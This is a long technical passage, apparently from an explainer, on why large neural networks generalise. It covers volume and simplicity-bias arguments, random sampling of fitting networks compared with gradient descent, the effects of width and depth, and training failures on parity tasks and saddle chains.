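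The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, does this without visiting more than a tiny fraction of the settings. Suppose networks of type X are a million times as common as networks of type Y. A random walk through the settings would see almost nothing but X. If the walk accepts every proposed step from X to Y, but only one in a million from Y to X, it will spend equal time on both. The bias that evens out the visits therefore reveals the ratio. The algorithm finds this bias by trial and error:

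1. Start from a random network and assume that g is 1 for every combination of A and Q.
2. Propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments), and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), so that the walk often refuses to move to combinations that seem common.
4. Add a fixed amount to log g for the combination where the walk now stands, which discourages it from staying or returning.
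5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, halve the amount added in step 4 and reset the visit counts. Repeat until the amount is tiny.

The amount started at 1 and had to fall to 2^−17 or less. To save time, Pakman and colleagues looked only at networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. They split this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each on its own graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. Each estimate for 300 or 600 images still took 11 to 27 days.

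The number of networks that fit all the training images peaks at a particular test accuracy and falls rapidly on either side. A randomly drawn fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that peak, so the researchers used the peak accuracy as the score for random sampling. They compared it with BinaryConnect, a training method that keeps a continuous value behind each binary weight for gradients to adjust.

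The table gives the test accuracy for random sampling first, then for gradient descent on the full training set. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer to the base network, and the wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
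| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

With 30 images, gradient descent on the full training set beats the randomly drawn networks by 21 to 30 percentage points. With 600 images, it leads by 5.4 to 13.5 points, and SGD with small batches leads by 6.7 to 11.7. Gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so noise from small batches does not explain training's advantage here.

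These accuracies also imply that Guess and Check would need far too many tries to fit 600 images. If random sampling never exceeds 28.5% accuracy with up to 30 images, 66.6% with up to 300 and 75.0% with up to 600, the rule for how many more tries each extra example takes gives at least about 10^100 tries for the base network on MNIST. Many settings still fit the images, since even if only one in 10^200 did, that would be more than 10^22,600 settings.

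Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually did slightly better in wider networks. The gain was 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons, with almost no change in the other. The effect of depth was mixed. They attribute these differences from the earlier study to the particular networks and data sets.

### Does the amount of data settle the disagreement?

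Pakman and colleagues think that the gap between randomly drawn fits and trained networks largely closes as the training set grows. With few images, they argue, the fits vary widely in test accuracy, and training reaches unusually good ones. As images are added, the fits concentrate in a narrow range of accuracy, and the typical fit approaches what training achieves. In every case they examined, the number of fits at each accuracy did become more sharply peaked with more data.

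Volume clearly accounts for much of how well trained networks generalise. With 600 MNIST images, random sampling brings the base network 65 points above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and gradient descent brings it 78.5 points above. The typical fit thus achieves about 83% of gradient descent's improvement, compared with only 38% when there are 30 images. Fits that do no better than guessing are therefore rare by volume, and they become rarer as the data grow.

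But the gaps do not shrink steadily. All 12 narrow between 30 and 300 images, whether the comparison is with gradient descent or SGD, but 4 widen between 300 and 600. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, may be due to chance, since the training results there vary by four to six points between runs.

A gap in percentage points also has to shrink eventually if both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the base network on MNIST, though, the ratio of their errors grows. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. In all six rows of the table, gradient descent with 300 images does better than random sampling with 600, so training still makes better use of the data at the largest size tested.

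A more serious problem for the reconciliation is that Yang and colleagues used only 250 MNIST training images, fewer than the 300 at which gradient descent leads by 8 to 17 points in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. The amount of data alone can't explain why random fits did better than gradient descent in one case and worse in the other.

The networks differed much more in size. Those of Yang and colleagues had between 362 and 1,002 parameters for the 250 images, whereas Pakman and colleagues' had at least 75,958 weights. A network with few parameters has far less freedom to fit the images in ways that generalise badly, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that random fits had a larger advantage in narrow networks. The size of the network relative to the data may therefore matter more than the number of images. This remains a conjecture, because the studies also differ in their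 kinds of weights, training methods and definitions of a good fit. If it is right, volume best explains generalisation in networks with few parameters to spare, although it was meant to explain it in networks with many.

Mingard and colleagues found that randomly drawn and trained networks generalised almost equally well with 10,000 images. This is the strongest evidence that the gap closes in large networks too, but it relies on the infinite-width approximation. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues still called the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025).

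A theorem now covers part of this question for continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a ReLU network with D layers of W units and drew its weights uniformly from all the settings, within fixed bounds, that fit n examples. If a smaller network with d layers of w units can reproduce the true labels, then with high probability the random network is wrong on at most a fraction of about

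wdWD / n

of new inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Wrong" means further from the true value than a chosen tolerance. The proof relies on the many ways in which a large network can imitate a small one.

For example, if W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the network has about nine million parameters, but the bound is 300,000/n, so it becomes informative at a few hundred thousand examples. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about Wε, so it is useful for this network only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

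Madhow and Wang thus proved that randomly drawn networks that fit the data can do well on new data without help from the training method, although they note that finding networks this way isn't feasible. Their bound is compatible with a gap between random and trained networks like the one in Pakman and colleagues' table, as long as the random networks' error keeps falling as the data grow, so it doesn't show that random networks do as well as trained ones.

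## Is it the number of dimensions that matters, or the architecture?

Two models with nearly the same number of parameters can fit the same training data but perform very differently on new data. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 on the CIFAR-10 training images. Both fitted those images perfectly, but the ResNet classified 92% of the test images correctly and the linear model 49%.

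The linear model may have had more dimensions than that. It gave a weight to every pixel value and to every product of two pixel values, with the products taken from images shrunk to half size. The 3,072 pixel values, 295,296 products and a constant add up to exactly 298,369. A standard linear classifier needs a separate set of weights for each of the ten classes, so the real total may have been about three million.

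The linear model's loss is also convex, so it has no bad local minima. The training method doesn't explain the difference either, since both models were trained with SGD. Huang and colleagues trained another image network, VGG13, with 13 different methods, and it beat the linear model by a wide margin every time.

A parameter count can also mislead by making a flexible model look simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α. For any n, there is a set of n points such that every possible labelling can be fitted by choosing a suitable α.

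The remaining difference is the architecture, which determines which function each parameter setting produces. In the linear model, each function has essentially one set of weights, while in a ResNet many settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A ResNet also applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which feature matters.

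### Some functions get more room than others

Small logic circuits, whose possible designs can be counted by hand, show how functions come to have unequal shares. Each circuit has two binary inputs, x and y, and three gates, each of which is either AND or OR. The first two gates each take two signals, chosen from x, not-x, y and not-y, and the third gate combines their outputs. This allows 4⁴ × 2³ = 2,048 circuits, but there are only 16 functions of two binary inputs, so an even split would give each function 128 circuits.

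| Function | Circuits for each |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 416 |
| AND or OR of the two inputs, with either one negated or not (eight functions) | 104 |
| One input or its negation (four functions) | 88 |
| Exclusive-or and its opposite | 16 |

The constant functions have 26 times as many circuits as exclusive-or, because there are many ways to make signals cancel and few ways to build exclusive-or. Simpler functions don't always have more circuits, since a function that returns a single input has slightly fewer than AND.

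Now suppose we draw circuits at random until one gives 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10. Only two functions fit these examples, "always 0" with 416 circuits and "x AND y" with 104, so the circuit we draw has an 80% chance of giving 0 for the remaining input, 11. This bias towards functions with many circuits helps if the target is "always 0". If the examples come from exclusive-or instead, the functions that fit are exclusive-or, with 16 circuits, and "x OR y", with 104. The same bias then makes the prediction for 11 wrong 87% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip.

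*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reports a similar count for a neural network, made by sampling. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The r-th most common one had a probability of about

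1 / (88.7 r)

which is about 1% for the most common. Extended to the rarest function, this rule implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can measure only the first ten or so.

The common functions were all simple. The paper explains this with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f. K(f) is the complexity of f, estimated from how well a compression method shortens the list of its 128 outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a network has a simplicity bias. It does suggest that these probabilities should change little as the network gains parameters, once the network is large enough to express nearly every function. If so, the bias does not come from high dimension.

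### A bias strong enough to matter

Even if a random network is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, complex functions may still be more likely overall, because there are far more of them. The LessWrong post *a brief note on simplicity bias 1* makes this point with strings of zeros and ones, most of which are disorderly. Similarly, about 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If a random network computes each with probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as the very simplest.

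Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with the same seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. When they drew the weights from a distribution of the standard width, the two factors nearly cancelled, and random networks were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With tanh units, a wider distribution weakens the bias toward simple functions. When they made the distribution eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, yet most random networks computed complex functions.

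The researchers trained both versions, which had exactly the same number of parameters, on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the version with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weak bias. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

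Wider starting weights also change the training itself, and Peleg and Hein had found that large starting weights hinder SGD. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting, without any training, how complex the functions found by training would be. They used the share of random networks at each level of complexity and the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both versions.

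Calculations for infinitely wide networks also gave results close to those from the small trained networks. Mingard and colleagues concluded that size is "not an important factor" in why such networks generalise at all, though it can affect how well they generalise.

### Why bad fits die out as examples are added

Data can make up for a weak bias. A network that misclassifies a fraction E of all inputs gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − E)^n. Martinetz and Martinetz (2023) built a theorem on this in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?* Averaged over all possible training sets, a fraction (1 − E)^n of the volume of a region of parameter space with error E fits the training data, so the regions with the largest errors shrink fastest as n grows.

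Suppose that settings with a 40% error rate take up a million times as much room as settings with a 10% error rate, and that there are no others. Among the settings that fit every example so far, each new example multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. After 34 examples, the two groups take up about equal room. After 50, the settings with a 40% error rate take up only about 0.2% of the total.

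In general, the average volume of bad fits, divided by the average volume of all fits, is at most

(1/g) e^(−εn/2)

Here a fit is bad if its error is at least ε above the lowest attainable, and g is the fraction of all settings whose error is within ε/2 of the lowest. The exponent contains the number of examples but not the number of parameters. The number of parameters can matter only through g, though that effect could be large. If the worse settings in the example started with 10^1000 times as much room as the better ones, instead of a million times, reaching equal shares would take about 5,700 examples.

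The formula compares two averages, so the average share of bad fits could be larger than its result. It won't be if the bad share does not tend to be higher for training sets that few settings fit. Martinetz and Martinetz couldn't prove that this condition holds in general, but they found no violation in their experiments.

Those experiments used random weights for three networks that had to separate two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions. The first had one hidden layer of 10 units and 120 weights. The second had 100 hidden units and 1,200 weights, yet its errors had almost the same distribution. With 30 training examples, about three quarters of the random fits from either network had a test error below 20%.

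The third network had 1,020 weights, arranged in ten hidden layers of ten units. Its errors had a tall peak at 50%, from weight settings that give the same answer to every input, and the number of bad fits fell more slowly. Arranging about a thousand weights into a deeper network therefore changed the results, while using ten times as many weights had made almost no difference.

Martinetz and Martinetz also drew random fits from two much larger networks, which had to tell aeroplanes from motorbikes. With ten training images of each, fits from VGG19, which has 140 million weights, averaged 75% accuracy on new images and did better than fits from ResNet-18, which has 11 million. The networks also differ in architecture, so this is not good evidence that the extra weights helped.

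### A narrow teacher inside a wide student

For some networks, counting the settings that compute the right function gives a lower bound on g. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some narrow network, the teacher, labels every input correctly, and counts the ways a wider network, the student, can copy it.

Take networks with one hidden layer and no biases, in which each weight has one of Q possible values, including zero. The student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those silenced units can be anything. With d₀ inputs, d* teacher units and d student units, this fixes only d₀d* + d weights. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with a probability of at least

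Q^−(d₀d* + d)

Guess and Check needs few examples when random networks compute the right function fairly often, as the last section explained. Here, about (d₀d* + d) ln Q / ε examples are enough for an error below ε. The table shows this number for 100 inputs, a teacher with ten units, 16 possible values per weight and an error of 5%.

| Student units | Weights in the student | Weights that have to be right | Sufficient examples |
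|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 2,000 | about 111,000 |
| 2,000 | 202,000 | 3,000 | about 167,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 11,000 | about 610,000 |

A bound based on all the weights would require about 5.6 million examples for the narrowest of these students. Each extra unit adds 101 dimensions but only one weight that has to be right. Extra width therefore does little harm in this theorem, but it doesn't help.

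In deeper networks, the design of the units can change the bound a good deal. If the student has two successive hidden layers of 1,000 units each and the teacher's layers have ten, a plain student has to get 10,010 parameters right between those two layers. If every unit also has an adjustable multiplier, as in many modern networks, setting that multiplier to zero turns off the unit, and the number falls to 2,100.

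The weak point is the assumption that a small enough teacher network exists. The bound matches the 30% error of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet only if the labels could be produced by a similar network with an eighth of the channels and about 241,000 parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues could not check whether one exists, because it may be infeasible to train small networks that well even if suitable weights exist. For continuous weights, their theorem covers only networks with two layers of weights and requires the data to lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's boundaries. Madhow and Wang later covered deep networks with continuous weights.

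Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proved a similar result for circuits of AND and OR gates like the ones counted earlier, but much larger. If the smallest circuit for the target has L gates and there are m binary inputs, a large random circuit computes the target with probability at least about (8m)^−L. This bound does not depend on the size of the random circuits. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels (m = 784) and a million training images, the proof guarantees 90% accuracy on new images for targets of up to about 12,000 gates. Choosing uniformly among all possible functions that fit the training images would give only chance accuracy on new ones.

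### Width and depth can have opposite effects

Berchenko argued that wide networks and deep ones favour simple functions for different reasons. In a very wide network, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, which makes the network a Gaussian process. In a deep, narrow network, the output tends to stop depending on the input. In a ReLU network without biases, a layer of w units outputs all zeros with probability 2^−w, and every later layer then outputs zeros too. With ten units per layer, this happens within 1,000 layers in about 62% of random networks, for any given input.

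*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* works out how width and depth affect Guess and Check in matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. The table is known to have low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The model is a product of d matrices, where d is the depth and the inner dimension k is the width. The width is large enough for the model to produce a table of any rank, so the measurements fit many different tables.

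A 2 × 2 table shows the difficulty. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, but its last entry is missing. If the table has rank one, the second row is a multiple of the first, so the missing entry is 6. Without that restriction, any number fits.

The paper's first theorem covers activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, as well as networks with no activation function. It shows that as the width k grows, Guess and Check loses any advantage on the unmeasured part of the table over a random draw that ignores the measurements. Each entry is a sum of many random terms, so for large k the entries behave like independent normal random numbers, and knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. For normally distributed weights, the advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers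 the table in the linear case with two matrices and suitable measurements. According to the paper, this was the first proof that gradient descent can beat Guess and Check.

The second theorem, by contrast, shows that depth can help. If the true table has rank one, the activation is linear and the product is rescaled to a fixed size, Guess and Check's probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the rest. If each multiplication stretches the leading direction 10% more than the next, it is about 14,000 times as long after 100 multiplications, so the product is very nearly a table of rank one. This bias toward rank one helps because the true table also has rank one. The theorem doesn't cover tables of higher rank.

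In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, Guess and Check did worse as the matrix product got wider and better as it got deeper, while gradient descent did well in nearly all cases. Adding width and adding depth both increase the number of parameters, but the theorems predict opposite effects, even for two designs with the same number of parameters, such as two matrices with a width of 25 and ten with a width of 5, which both have 250.

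The result about width seems to conflict with the close match between SGD and infinitely wide networks on handwritten digits, probably because the inputs differ. In matrix factorisation, each column of the table is the network's output for a different input, and these inputs are all perpendicular. In a very wide network of this kind, the outputs for perpendicular inputs are unrelated. Two pictures of a 7 overlap, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them similar outputs.

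The theorems also don't settle what happens in ordinary networks. They contain unspecified constants, and they use different distributions of random weights for width and depth. The theorem about width keeps the required training loss fixed as the network widens, so Guess and Check might still work in wide networks if the requirement were stricter. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, Guess and Check got worse with depth and hardly changed with width.

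### Is the volume explanation circular?

The claim that training finds good solutions because they take up the most room still has a problem. Whether a solution is good depends on the test data, but the volumes depend only on the network and the training data. In the small circuit example, "always 0" has four times the room of "x AND y" after three examples. Good solutions take up the most room if the fourth label is 0, and bad ones do if it is 1, although the volumes are the same in both cases. Pakman and colleagues therefore call volume, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". The quantity g in Martinetz and Martinetz's bound has the same limitation, because it measures how well the architecture suits the task without explaining why.

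The best reply is to describe the bias without mentioning the test data. The architecture and the distribution of random weights fix a probability for every function before anyone looks at a label. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether the bias suits a task then becomes a separate question, and the training data can help to answer it. Let P be the probability that a random network fits all n training examples. A standard theorem, which *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* applies to neural networks, states that with probability 1 − δ the average error of random fits satisfies

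−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

Every quantity on the right-hand side of the bound can be estimated without test data. With 1,000 two-class examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error below 12% if P is 10^−50. If the network fits the labels no more often than coin flips would, P is 2^−1000 and the bound is 51%, which is no better than guessing. The bound applies to random fits, so it holds for SGD only if SGD finds fits with probability roughly proportional to their volume.

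Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simplicity" in such explanations. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to its performance on new data, although classical learning theory has theorems about small classes of functions. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) further argues that every predictor favours functions that are simple in some language, and questions whether the compression measure used for neural networks can serve as a proxy for a universal one.

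The bound above still holds under this objection because it doesn't depend on simplicity. It would also hold for a network biased towards complicated functions, provided that the bias was fixed in advance. But the objection does show that the explanation depends on the tasks people give to neural networks, which tend to be ones that random networks solve unusually often. No theorem about architecture can establish that tendency, because every learner does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions.

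Experiments can test this by changing the task. In Mingard and colleagues' seven-input networks, the advantage of the strong bias shrank as the target function became more complex. The same happened on MNIST when they replaced a quarter and then half of the training labels with wrong ones. Wrong labels also make a task less predictable, however, so the seven-input result is clearer evidence.

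## Where does training still fail, however large the network?

Even if bad minima are few and fill almost no space, training can still fail. The starting weights may be unusual, the gradient may contain almost no information about the target, or the descent may take too long. Separately, many of the theorems assume a perfect fit to the training data, which language models never reach.

### Starting from memorised noise

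Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, built harmful starting weights from the training images alone, without using the true labels:

1. Make several copies of each training image, and set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train the network from ordinary starting weights until it fits these labels.
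4. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

They tried this with four architectures on four image datasets. Plain SGD still fitted the true labels perfectly in nearly every case, but accuracy on new images fell by up to 40 percentage points. Making more copies in step 1 lowered accuracy further. The table shows the average test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which fitted practically all the training images in every case.

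| Training method | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation (random crops and flips) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD moved the weights by about 95% of their final length when it began from an ordinary start, but by only 21% when it began from the harmful one. This suggests that it changed a bad solution only slightly before stopping. Bad solutions may take up very little of parameter space, but SGD can still end at one if it starts nearby.

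Liu and colleagues argue that weight decay and augmentation penalise complicated functions everywhere in the landscape, including where the fit is still poor, and so make simple solutions easier to find. This doesn't explain the result for momentum, which penalises nothing but almost fully repaired the damage by itself. At the setting they used, momentum can make steps ten times as long when the direction is steady, so longer steps may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues also note that a very large learning rate might force plain SGD out of a bad start.

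They also found that with all three techniques, the weights moved 12.4 times their final length from the harmful start. The starting weights must therefore have been at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones, so much of this distance may come from weight decay shrinking the weights rather than from moving to a distant part of the landscape.

This is not a practical danger, because nobody trains on random labels first by accident. But it shows that plain SGD's bias toward simple solutions is too weak to overcome a bad start, and that any explanation based on the rarity of bad minima must include where training begins.

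### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

Training can also fail on parity functions from ordinary starting weights. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of them is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on this task, more than the 3d/2 units that are enough to represent any parity function. Learning got harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

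To see why, write the label h(x) as +1 or −1, the network's output as f(x), and the gradient of that output with respect to the weights as ∇f(x). For squared loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

∇L = E[f(x) ∇f(x)] − E[h(x) ∇f(x)]

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. For each weight, it measures the correlation between the label and that weight's effect on the output. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of one fixed function with all 2^d parity functions can add up to no more than that function's average square. If the hidden subset is random, the average squared length of the second term is therefore at most

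G² / 2^d

where G² is the average squared length of ∇f. The choice of subset typically changes the gradient by about G/33,000 for 30 bits, and by about G/10¹⁵ for 100.

The bound holds for every weight setting and every architecture, and its proof does not involve minima or saddles. A training run takes almost the same path whichever subset is hidden.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem does not prove that SGD can't learn parity. The theorem concerns gradients averaged over all inputs, but SGD uses gradients from particular examples, and the right algorithm could reconstruct the hidden subset from those. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and slightly more than d equations usually determine the subset, so the examples contain information that averaging destroys. *Provable limitations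 of deep learning* (2018) conjectured that SGD could learn random parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights, unlike the random ones ordinarily used.

### When extra width helps

The task is easier if the hidden subset is known to be small. There are only 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen small network designs on such sparse parities, with up to 30 bits and subsets of up to four. Each design solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, for at least one of the learning rates they tried. One design had ten ReLU units, and another was a single unit with a sine activation function.

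Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if training were a random search. Judged by accuracy alone, though, a run on the plateau looks like a random search or looks stuck in a bad minimum.

The gradient explains what happens during the plateau. If the bits are +1 or −1, the label y is the product of the k hidden bits. The gradient for a unit's weight on bit i is proportional to the average of

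xᵢ σ′(w·x) y

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Since xᵢ² = 1, multiplying y by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if it is one of the hidden bits and adds it if it isn't. The gradient therefore measures how σ′ correlates with a product of k − 1 bits for relevant inputs, and of k + 1 bits for irrelevant ones. In suitable units, these correlations are of order n^(−(k−1)/2) and n^(−(k+1)/2) for n input bits. For 3 bits out of 50 that is 1/50 against 1/2,500, leaving out constants. The weights on the relevant bits can thus pull ahead long before accuracy changes. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that gradient flow spends nearly all the time before it succeeds with an error of at least 49%.

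A larger network can speed up this search. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved that to succeed with probability δ, gradient descent needs

parameters × steps × examples per gradient ≥ about (δ/2) × number of possible subsets

leaving out logarithms. The bound assumes that the errors from estimating gradients on a limited number of examples can take the least helpful form. For an even chance of success, the product has to reach about 4,900 for 3 bits out of 50, which any network can manage. For 50 bits out of 100 it has to reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸. A network with a trillion parameters that trains for a million steps would then need 25 billion examples for each gradient. With 100 bits out of 200, the same network would need about 2 × 10⁴⁰. Width can be traded for data or time, but no fixed width is enough for every parity.

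Edelman and colleagues also showed how width trades against data by starting each hidden unit with s of its weights set to 1 and the others to 0. A unit's s inputs include all k relevant bits with a probability of about (s/n)^k. A smaller s makes such units rarer but reduces the number of examples they need to identify the relevant bits. With k = 4, halving s requires 16 times as many units but only an eighth as many examples. Their theorem covers this special initialization, but in about 200,000 training runs, some with ordinary starting weights, wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data and fewer steps. Width also helped almost consistently on real tabular data. In these cases, extra dimensions help by giving the search more starting points, and this explanation doesn't require them to remove any traps.

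Extra width helps only if the first layer can still learn. In the extremely wide networks that neural tangent kernel theory describes, the weights hardly change during training. Edelman and colleagues note that such a network, whatever its size, needs at least on the order of n^k examples to learn a sparse parity (the parity of k of the n input bits).

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, argue that the number of units is the wrong measure of width. They define effective width as the number of basic functions needed to approximate every unit's output by weighted sums. A thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of 1. For networks with non-negative starting weights, and assuming that errors average out over fresh examples, they derived the condition

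effective width × examples ≈ n^(k−1)

for the gradient to reveal the target, up to constants and logarithms. For 3 bits out of 100 the product is 10,000, so raising the effective width from 10 to 100 reduces the number of examples from about 1,000 to about 100. Once the subset is known, about k units are enough to compute the parity, however many inputs there are. The wide network is therefore useful for finding the solution but not for representing it.

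The experiments by Singh and colleagues used only 5 to 11 bits and roughly agreed with the predicted growth. With 10 bits, networks with greater effective width fit their training data faster, but beyond a certain width they took longer to reach good accuracy on new data. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer then fits the examples so quickly that little error remains to guide the first layer.

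### Saddles that take too long to pass

Gradient descent can also be slow when the gradient contains the right information. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from random starting weights has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle, which is a saddle with at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue. The result holds if the loss is twice differentiable, its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the step size is below 1/L.

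The proof extends the example x² − y², where only runs that start at exactly y = 0 end at the saddle. Near any strict saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have no volume. With steps below 1/L, no two points move to the same place, so every step can be traced backwards. The starting points that reach that surface after any number of steps therefore have no volume either.

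Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a random start and small enough steps has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, provided there are at most countably many of them. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) removed that condition, which matters for large networks because their critical points often form continuous families. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extended the result to other methods that use only first derivatives. The theorem still doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their loss has kinks.

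None of these results establishes how long the escape takes. A single saddle usually causes little delay. On x² − y², the run described earlier escaped in 38 steps, and starting a thousand times closer to y = 0 doubles that number. The delay grows only logarithmically as the starting distance shrinks.

Gradient descent can take far longer to escape a chain of saddles than a single one. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth landscape in d dimensions where gradient descent must pass d saddles in a row. To leave each saddle, one parameter must grow. While gradient descent stays near one saddle, the parameter that must grow at the next keeps shrinking. A longer stay at one saddle therefore brings it closer to the next, where it stays longer still.

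In their example, gradient descent spends at least about 3.7 times as long near each saddle as near the one before. With 10 parameters, it needs at least 136,000 steps to pass all the saddles, and with 100 it needs more than 10⁵⁶. A run that passes them all can end only in one of 2^d minima, where d is the number of parameters, and these are all equally low. The landscape therefore has no bad minima, but training time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zuo (2020) found such delays even in two dimensions, in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*.

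Random noise solves the problem in Du and colleagues' landscape. Whenever the gradient is very small, their modified method moves the parameters to a random point nearby. The parameter that had almost vanished is then about as large as the noise, so every saddle takes about the same time to pass. Chi Jin and colleagues had already proved a general version. If the loss stays equally smooth as the dimension grows, the number of steps grows only as a power of the dimension's logarithm.

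SGD's noise may not help it escape a saddle, because the variation between batches may be absent in the direction that leads away. Du and colleagues expect that SGD can also take exponential time in the worst case, unless its noise has a component in every direction. However, they designed their landscape to be difficult, and it does not come from a neural network, so it shows only what could happen.

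The guarantees for noise also require strict saddles. Furman and colleagues suggest that parity may be hard for their tree tensor networks because its loss landscape has much flatter saddles, such as the half-learned setting described earlier. That saddle gets flatter as the number of bits grows. With 64 bits, halving the distance from the saddle shrinks the largest possible drop in the loss by a factor of more than eight billion.

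### When data outnumber parameters

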